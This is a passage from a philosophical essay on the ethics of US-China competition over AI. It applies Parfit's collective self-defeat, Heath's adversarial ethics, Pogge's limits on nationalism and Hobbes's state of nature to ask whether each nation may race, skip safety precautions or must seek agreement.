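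The revisions may also look ad hoc, as though Parfit had added them only to avoid counterexamples. Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-relative consequentialism and collective self-defeat*, defends them in three ways. First, common-sense morality is already a varied collection of principles, so it is legitimate to add another to answer a serious objection. Second, the revisions have a deeper rationale, because Parfit argues that moral thinking often considers the effects of each person's act and ignores what people do together. The fishermen make this mistake when each notices only that his own extra catch harms each neighbor very little. Third, if the critics are right that ordinary morality already contains such rules, Parfit has added nothing that could be ad hoc.

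The deeper rationale is the most convincing of these defenses, though Hammerton acknowledges that some philosophers dispute it. The same principle explains why overfishing is wrong and why every driver in a traffic jam is partly at fault, so it wasn't invented just to save a theory from the example of the two parents. The last defense concedes the most, since it rests on the claim that the revisions were unnecessary.

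### Whether the argument applies to a permission

Parfit criticizes a morality that gives people partial aims and duties. The symmetry argument begins with a weaker claim, that a nation *may* favor itself. Suppose A and B believe only that a government is permitted to rescue its own people first. If both send their boats across the border, neither does anything wrong, and 30,000 people survive in each country, which is the best joint result. People who follow this morality therefore aren't certain to do worse, so Parfit's definition doesn't fit it. It is even unclear what it would mean for both nations to fail to follow a permission.

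A principle that Hammerton takes from the philosophers Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau leads to the same conclusion. They hold that a morality is defective if everyone would have more moral reason to prefer a world in which they all acted wrongly to one in which they all acted rightly. A *duty* to rescue compatriots first fails this test in the floods, because the better result requires both governments to do wrong. A permission to rescue them first passes, because mutual rescue is then not wrong. On this view, the permission is not defective, and the governments that chose to use it are to blame, just as a driver who crashes in thick fog at sixty miles an hour is to blame even if the speed limit is sixty.

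The opposite answer starts from the fact that few governments treat favoring their own people as optional. Reciprocity and Goodin's idea of assigned protectors both support a duty to protect citizens, while a mere permission to favor them fits a private citizen like Ruth much better than it fits an official. If the duty is to do the best it can for its citizens, a government has to race in a prisoner's dilemma, and Parfit's argument applies in full. If the duty is only to keep them reasonably safe, the government may be able to hold back without failing them.

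Even a morality that merely permits nations to race or hold back can contribute to a race if governments then choose by national interest. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing serves each nation's interest, so both race and both lose. The permission isn't self-defeating, because it requires nothing, and the theory of national interest isn't undermined, because it concerns what is best for each nation separately. But someone who thinks, as Parfit does, that many such dilemmas need a moral solution will say that a morality that leaves the choice to self-interest has failed. Similarly, if driving at a permitted sixty in fog keeps causing crashes, road authorities lower the limit rather than blaming only the drivers.

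Parfit also offers a test that covers permissions. He imagines people choosing a code of conduct to encourage in public and teach in schools. Suppose A's government is choosing a rule for both countries and cares only about its own people. If each government may always put its own people first, and both do, A has 10,000 survivors. Under R3, A has 30,000 if each government trusts the other to send its boats, so A's government would choose R3. The test compares the results of each rule, so it makes no difference whether a rule commands a harmful act or merely allows it.

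The condition about trust is a weakness, however. If each government expects the other to rescue its own people, R3 allows both to do the same, and each country is back to 10,000 survivors even though both have obeyed Parfit's revised morality. Fullhart's broader term, *possibly directly self-defeating*, covers any theory that people can follow successfully while achieving its aims less well than they could have. A bare permission to favor one's own people fits this description if the morality also treats their safety as an aim, and so does R3. If allowing a bad joint result were enough to void a permission, that would also count against Parfit's own proposal.

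So his argument gives no good reason to declare the permission void, but it gives a better reason to limit it. The limit is fairly narrow, since R3 differs from the bare permission only in not allowing a nation to race when it expects its rival to hold back. Kuflik's free rider suggests why R3 is right, at least when the two nations have an understanding, since a nation that races then is taking advantage of the other's sacrifice.

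Without an understanding, fairness may require less than R3, because the duty not to be a free rider depends on why the other side is holding back. A fisherman who stays ashore because he prefers farming hasn't made a sacrifice for his neighbors, and they don't cheat him by fishing. If China is developing AI slowly because it wants to build its own chips first, the United States doesn't exploit it by going faster. R3 would still require American restraint if a joint race would be worse for both, because R3 depends only on what each nation expects the other to do.

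## When rivals may each favor their own side

A defense lawyer may try hard to win an acquittal for a man she suspects is guilty, while the prosecutor tries equally hard to convict him. We generally accept that both lawyers should be loyal to their side. If the rivalry over AI were like a trial, the United States and China could each be justified in trying to win, and the symmetry argument would be much weaker. We therefore need to know what makes this kind of contest acceptable.

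### Why some contests permit partiality

People sometimes achieve an aim best by aiming at something else. Pogge's *Cosmopolitanism* gives the example of criminal courts, which may be best at punishing only the guilty if they include lawyers who work to prevent punishment. Markets may likewise use resources efficiently even though buyers and sellers don't aim to.

The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), uses a footrace to explain how this works in sport and commerce. Suppose an organizer offers a prize to the fastest runner in a randomly chosen group. If they race at once, the most talented will probably win. If they have a year's notice, the less talented will train to catch up, and the most talented will train to stay ahead. If everyone trains equally, the same person wins, but all of them have worked much harder. The organizer has deliberately created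 a collective-action problem for the runners.

They did so because other people benefit. Spectators get a better race. Two bakers who undercut each other both lose profit, but their customers get cheaper bread. Heath calls a competition healthy if the benefits to people outside it outweigh the competitors' losses. That depends mostly on rules that keep competitors to methods that help others. Training and steroids both force rivals to do the same, but training usually improves an athlete's health, while steroids damage it. After Hungary privatized its food industry, some paprika makers improved the spice's color by adding ground-up old paint, much of it containing lead, which put pressure on their competitors to do the same. In 1994, after an epidemic of lead poisoning, officials had to take all the country's paprika off the shelves.

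The bakers are a counterexample to premise 4 as it stands. Suppose each bakery's manager owes a special duty to its owners. If both managers cut prices, both groups of owners do worse than if neither had, so the managers' loyalty is self-defeating. Under Parfit's revisions, it seems the managers should agree to keep prices high. But antitrust law generally forbids such agreements, and most people think it should, because customers would pay more. So a permission is not void or limited merely because two rivals who use it both do worse. We also have to consider how their rivalry affects everyone else.

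Arthur Applbaum, in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), is more skeptical about professional rivalry. Lawyers, business managers and public officials often claim that their roles permit acts that would otherwise be wrong. Applbaum finds the arguments for this weaker than people suppose, and concludes that institutions and their roles ordinarily cannot "mint moral permissions." He is especially suspicious of appeals to consent. A used-car buyer may fully expect the dealer to lie about defects, but this doesn't entitle the dealer to lie.

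As Heath reads him, Applbaum thinks that adversarial conduct usually wrongs the people it harms, but that the good done by the whole institution may sometimes make it permissible. A government therefore can't defend its conduct just by saying that it is competing with China and that this is how competitors behave. It has to show that the competition does enough good to make up for the harm.

### Testing the rivalry over AI

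Trials, races and markets work reasonably well because the competitors accept common rules and a referee enforces them. It also helps that the losers' losses are limited and that people who never entered the contest aren't seriously harmed. The rivalry between the United States and China meets these conditions in some respects and badly fails them in others.

The two governments have few agreed rules about AI. The incident line, the dialogue and the unwritten promise about military decisions could become the first. The ordinary law against attacking another country already applies to sabotage, but the governments have not agreed how thoroughly a developer must test a system before releasing it.

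AI rivalry also lacks a referee. Heath points out that sports need drug tests because athletes mainly want to win, and few would avoid steroids just for the good of the sport. No inspector can visit laboratories in both California and Hangzhou, so each government must judge its own conduct and its rival's, and neither is neutral.

American AI companies competing with one another are closer to Heath's model, because they share courts and regulators. But Heath thinks some ways of competing are wrong even where the law doesn't yet forbid them. A factory that saves money by polluting a river, for example, gains an advantage without becoming more efficient, and it pressures its competitors to pollute too. An AI lab that saves a month by skipping a safety test gains its advantage in the same way, and so does a nation that encourages labs to skip tests.

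The losses in most acceptable contests are limited. A convicted man may appeal, and a party that loses an election can run again. Voters would be foolish to hold an election if the winner could abolish the losing party. A country that lost the market for AI assistants would lose income and some influence, but countries have recovered from losing their shipbuilding or textile industries. A country that fell under another's dominance might never recover. If people lost control of AI altogether, the winner's losses would be unlimited too.

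People in countries outside the contest, such as Uruguay, would bear much of the danger without having entered it. Sinnicks (2022), in *On the Analogy Between Business and Sport*, objects to Heath's comparison because harms people risk voluntarily differ from harms they risk involuntarily. A boxer agrees to let his opponent hit him, but the spectators have made no such agreement. Most Americans and Chinese have not volunteered either, since they have little direct say over how fast the laboratories work.

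Outsiders also gain from some of the rivalry. If a Chinese company sells a good model cheaply and an American company cuts its prices in response, a school in Montevideo can afford better software. Ordinary price competition is as easy to defend between countries as between bakers. The gains come from competing on price and quality, while most of the added danger comes from competing to be first. Adversarial ethics can therefore justify a contest for customers, or even for scientific prizes, without justifying a race in which each side skips precautions to finish sooner.

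A contest can do without a referee if its possible losses are already small. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union raced to the Moon with hardly any common rules, and few people think either wronged the other by trying to get there first. The loser lost mainly prestige, and the astronauts, who took most of the risk, had volunteered. Rules and referees matter because they keep losses small and protect bystanders. The possible losses in a race to build AGI are enormous, so the lack of a referee is much more serious.

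### When a rival cheats

A government may admit that skipping safety tests is wrong and still say that it has no choice, because its rival skips them. Heath takes this plea seriously. In a competition, one person's misconduct harms everyone who behaves well. If one cyclist takes drugs, the honest cyclists start to lose, whereas a surgeon who performs unnecessary operations puts no pressure on other surgeons to do the same.

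Even so, Heath thinks that a competitor should "take the high road" and accept defeat if necessary. In his view, a rival's misconduct may excuse a competitor's own but never justify it. A justified act isn't wrong, whereas an excused act is wrong but other people shouldn't blame the person who did it. Green's *When is "Everyone's Doing It" A Moral Justification?* (1991) is more lenient and proposes five conditions under which other people's bad conduct can justify one's own. If Washington's haste is only excusable, it still wrongs the people a race endangers, and Washington should be looking for a way to stop.

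*Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, by Silver and Garofalo, proposes two conditions for excusing an agent that breaks a norm. First, the agent must have no assurance that others will obey the norms that protect it from them. Second, breaking the norm must be necessary to prevent a setback that would probably leave the agent unable to satisfy its vital interests, meaning what it needs to survive and live well. The paper's background example is the Irish banking crisis. The former chairman of Allied Irish Bank testified that if the bank had stopped lending during the property boom, its competitors would have served all its would-be borrowers within a week.

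The first condition probably holds for both AI rivals, since neither can check what the other does in its laboratories. The second is much harder to meet. A country facing subjection might have an excuse for some haste, but a country nine months ahead would have none for rushing merely to extend its lead to twelve. Silver and Garofalo are more generous to companies. They think a competitive disadvantage is enough to threaten a company's vital interests, if companies have such interests, which many philosophers doubt. This standard would be far too generous to nations, which survive being second in most industries.

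A nation's excuse also doesn't automatically extend to the people who work for it. Silver and Garofalo argue that employees usually can't claim it, because the state protects them from one another and many states support them if they lose their jobs. An American engineer who approves an unsafe system because her employer fears China can't claim to be living in a state of nature, though she may be able to plead that her employer threatened her.

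Heath also argues that companies should not oppose new rules meant to correct a market failure, a duty he thinks has no close parallel in sport. Oil companies fought the ban on leaded gasoline, and American carmakers fought mandatory seat belts. He considers this doubly wrong because the companies profited from the failure and then tried to preserve it. A similar rule should apply to governments that blame their haste on a rival. An athlete who takes steroids because everyone else does has a fair excuse until he votes against drug testing. Trump's refusal to allow "globalist regulation" weakens the American excuse for haste in the same way, unless he has good reason to think that no common rule could work.

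Heath's high road is harder for governments than for athletes. An athlete who refuses drugs gives up her own medal, but a government that refuses to cut corners may sacrifice the safety of people it has a duty to protect, so officials can't treat the choice as a matter of personal honor. That duty supports rushing only if rushing protects citizens. If the laboratory is likely to lose control of what it builds, those citizens are among the first people in danger.

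### Partiality in making the rules

If the two governments tried to write common rules, they would have to decide whether their negotiators may favor their own countries. In *The bounds of nationalism*, Pogge (1996) discusses what he calls common nationalism, the view that citizens and governments may, and perhaps should, care more about the survival and flourishing of their own state, culture and compatriots than about those of foreigners. He argues that this priority has important limits.

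In his essay on cosmopolitanism, Pogge argues that people may be partial in their private lives but not when they design or administer shared rules. A mother may choose her home and career with her own children in mind, but we expect her not to let their sex or skin color sway her vote on affirmative action in schools. We would also condemn a citizen who judged the invasion of Iraq by its effect on her investments. Pogge argues that people who help to shape rules among nations should likewise set aside their national loyalties and consider everyone affected.

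On this view, an American may cheer for American laboratories, and Congress may fund them. But if American officials help write an international rule on which models need inspection, they must not set the threshold so that the next American model falls just below it and the next Chinese one just above. The same restriction applies to Chinese officials. An inspector also must not overlook violations by her own country.

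A critic may reply that jurors must be impartial because that is their job, whereas a negotiator's job is to represent her country. A country would not send a diplomat who promised to weigh both sides equally. The American philosopher John Rawls likewise thought that rules among nations should come from agreements that peoples negotiate. Pogge objects that unequal bargaining power will shape these agreements and that they tend to neglect people in poorer countries. This objection is especially serious in AI, where most governments have almost nothing to bargain with.

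In a sensible middle position, negotiators from Washington and Beijing could press their own countries' interests when they discuss how many chips each side may buy or where inspectors will have their offices. But they should be impartial about how much danger the rules allow either country to impose on everyone else. Similarly, two builders may haggle over how to divide the profit from an apartment block, but they may not agree to leave out the fire escape.

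Pogge's distinction applies most easily when fair rules exist or someone is drafting them. For people without shared rules, he reports a further duty, from Kant, to help create just institutions with anyone they can't avoid affecting. The United States and China can't avoid affecting each other, so by this reasoning they should try to leave the condition in which each may do as it likes.

### Hobbes on a contest without rules

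In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes describes a condition in which everyone may favor himself. People are equal enough to be dangerous to one another, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or with help. They fight for gain, out of distrust and for glory. Distrust can draw even peaceful people into conflict. A farmer who is content with his own field may still need to overpower his neighbors, because some of them may enjoy conquest for its own sake, and he will not last long if he only defends himself while they grow stronger. A government that would be satisfied with parity in AI might seek a lead for the same reason.

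In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that as long as everyone keeps the right to everything, even to one another's bodies, nobody is secure, however strong or clever. He therefore derives two rules from reason, which he calls laws of nature. The first is that everyone should seek peace as far as there is hope of obtaining it, and may use every advantage of war when there is no such hope. The second is that everyone should be willing to give up the right to everything when others are willing too, keeping only as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself.

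Hobbes requires people to give up their right only when others are willing too, because he thought nobody was bound to make himself prey by giving it up alone. Silver and Garofalo stress that the laws of nature still bind people's consciences even when obeying them would be too dangerous. A person must go on wanting peace and must obey those laws whenever he safely can. A government that would race even if its rival verifiably stopped is therefore breaking Hobbes's law.

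Under Parfit's R3, two nations that each expect the other to race may both race indefinitely. Hobbes's first law also requires each to keep looking for peace while there is any hope of it.

Hobbes's solution for individuals is a sovereign who can make rules, settle disputes and enforce decisions. Without one, he thought, a person who keeps his side of a bargain first has no assurance that the other will follow. The United States and China will not accept a common sovereign. In a passage that Pogge quotes, Kant wrote that states should in theory join a world republic but would refuse. He thought the best substitute was an alliance to prevent war, though it would always be in danger of breaking up. An AI agreement with inspectors would have the same weakness, but it might still be worth having because inspectors could discover cheating early enough for the other side to resume its own work.

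#### Whether states are like people without a government

Hobbes used nations as an example of the state of nature, comparing their rulers to gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another. But he added that this posture does not cause the misery that individuals suffer without a government, because rulers protect the work of their own subjects. A French baker could make a living while his king prepared for war with Spain. States are also harder to destroy than people. A weak person can kill a strong one who is asleep, but a weak state can rarely destroy a strong one overnight. So states have less reason than individuals to give up their liberty, and the world has long survived without a common government over them.

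The danger of a shared catastrophe weakens the objection that states are unlike Hobbes's individuals. If people lost control of a sufficiently powerful AI system, borders would not protect ordinary people, and a strong state could be destroyed as suddenly as a man killed in his sleep. Nuclear weapons had already made states more like Hobbes's individuals. AI would increase the resemblance if an accident in one country's laboratory could ruin both countries without anyone deciding to attack. The size of that increase depends on the probability of such an accident, which nobody knows. The United States and China also remain unequal in ways that Hobbes's two men are not, since the leader can safely wait and the follower may not be able to.

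The same danger also narrows Hobbes's exemption. Hobbes excuses a man from disarming alone because the threat comes from other people, but in AI, part of the threat comes from a nation's own laboratories. Suppose two neighbors who distrust each other keep guns, and each also stores leaking barrels of gunpowder against their shared wall. Neither has to give up his gun first. But because a leaking barrel protects nobody, each should repair his own barrels whatever the other does.

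In practice, safety and defense are harder to separate, because a laboratory that spends six months on safety may fall behind its rivals in that time. Hobbes's exemption therefore excuses a nation from a precaution only if taking it would really leave the nation exposed. It does not excuse a government that neglects easy precautions, or a leading nation that could take more demanding ones and still be ahead.

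### Four verdicts on the permission

Suppose that if two nations each favored themselves in AI, they would race, and the race would leave both worse off. There are four plausible views of how this affects their permission to favor themselves.

One response to this symmetry is that each nation may still favor itself. The best argument for this is that the permission concerns what one nation may do, while a race results from the choices of two. Each government answers for its own choices, and a government that races against a racing rival may be protecting its people as well as it can. On this view, if the joint result is bad, the two countries need a treaty rather than a change to the moral permission.

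This view is harder to defend when a treaty is available. Suppose China offered a pause that inspectors could verify and that would make Americans safer. If the offer didn't affect Washington's permission to favor its own side, Washington would do nothing wrong by refusing and racing on. But the reason for that permission was concern for Americans. Defenders can't appeal to the bakers here, because the bakers' rivalry benefits their customers, whereas this race would endanger nearly everyone.

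On a milder view, each nation may still favor itself but must also seek agreement. Hobbes's first law of nature and the Kantian duty to create just institutions both support this view. It also fits the motives of a loyal government, which would want an agreement for its people's sake. Neither nation would have to love its rival or give up anything before the rival did.

A government could easily pretend to fulfill this duty by sending delegates to every meeting and telling its laboratories to hurry in between. To mean anything, the duty would have to require a government to propose limits that would make it give something up, accept inspection and refrain from blocking common rules. Even then, if honest talks failed, each nation would still be fully permitted to race, however dangerous the race had become.

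On a stricter view, a nation may race only if its rival refuses to restrain itself. Parfit's R3 has roughly this form, as does Hobbes's second law. The best argument for this view is fairness, because it forbids a nation to exploit its rival's restraint but doesn't require any nation to leave itself vulnerable to a rival that races.

As with R3, two governments that were both willing to stop could still race if neither trusted the other. The condition would also give the most freedom to the government that thought worst of its rival. A nation could reasonably be required to test its belief by making a serious offer before relying on the permission. That would combine the condition with the duty to seek agreement, and each would make up for a weakness in the other. Even then, a rival's refusal should not permit unlimited haste, because people in other countries, who had no part in the refusal,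 would still be in danger.

The strictest view is that neither rival may favor its own side. The best argument for it is that the AI race lacks the kind of institution that makes other contests between partial sides acceptable. Lawyers may fight for their clients because the court protects both sides and serves the public. No institution does this for the United States and China, and their race would put the public at risk. If Applbaum is right that even a working institution can't easily give people permission to do harm, having no institution can't give it either.

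The symmetry argument would rule out too much if it applied to every form of national partiality. Denmark's decision to give Danish pupils AI tutors harms nobody and needs no neutral arbiter. A government forbidden to favor its own citizens at all would have to give its rival's people equal weight, even if the rival did not do the same. Forbidding all partiality would not reliably prevent a race either, since impartial governments can race too.

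A defender of the symmetry argument could instead say that it rules out only the permission to skip precautions. This claim is much easier to believe, but it hardly needs the argument, because the limit on endangering foreigners would hold even if a government had no rival.
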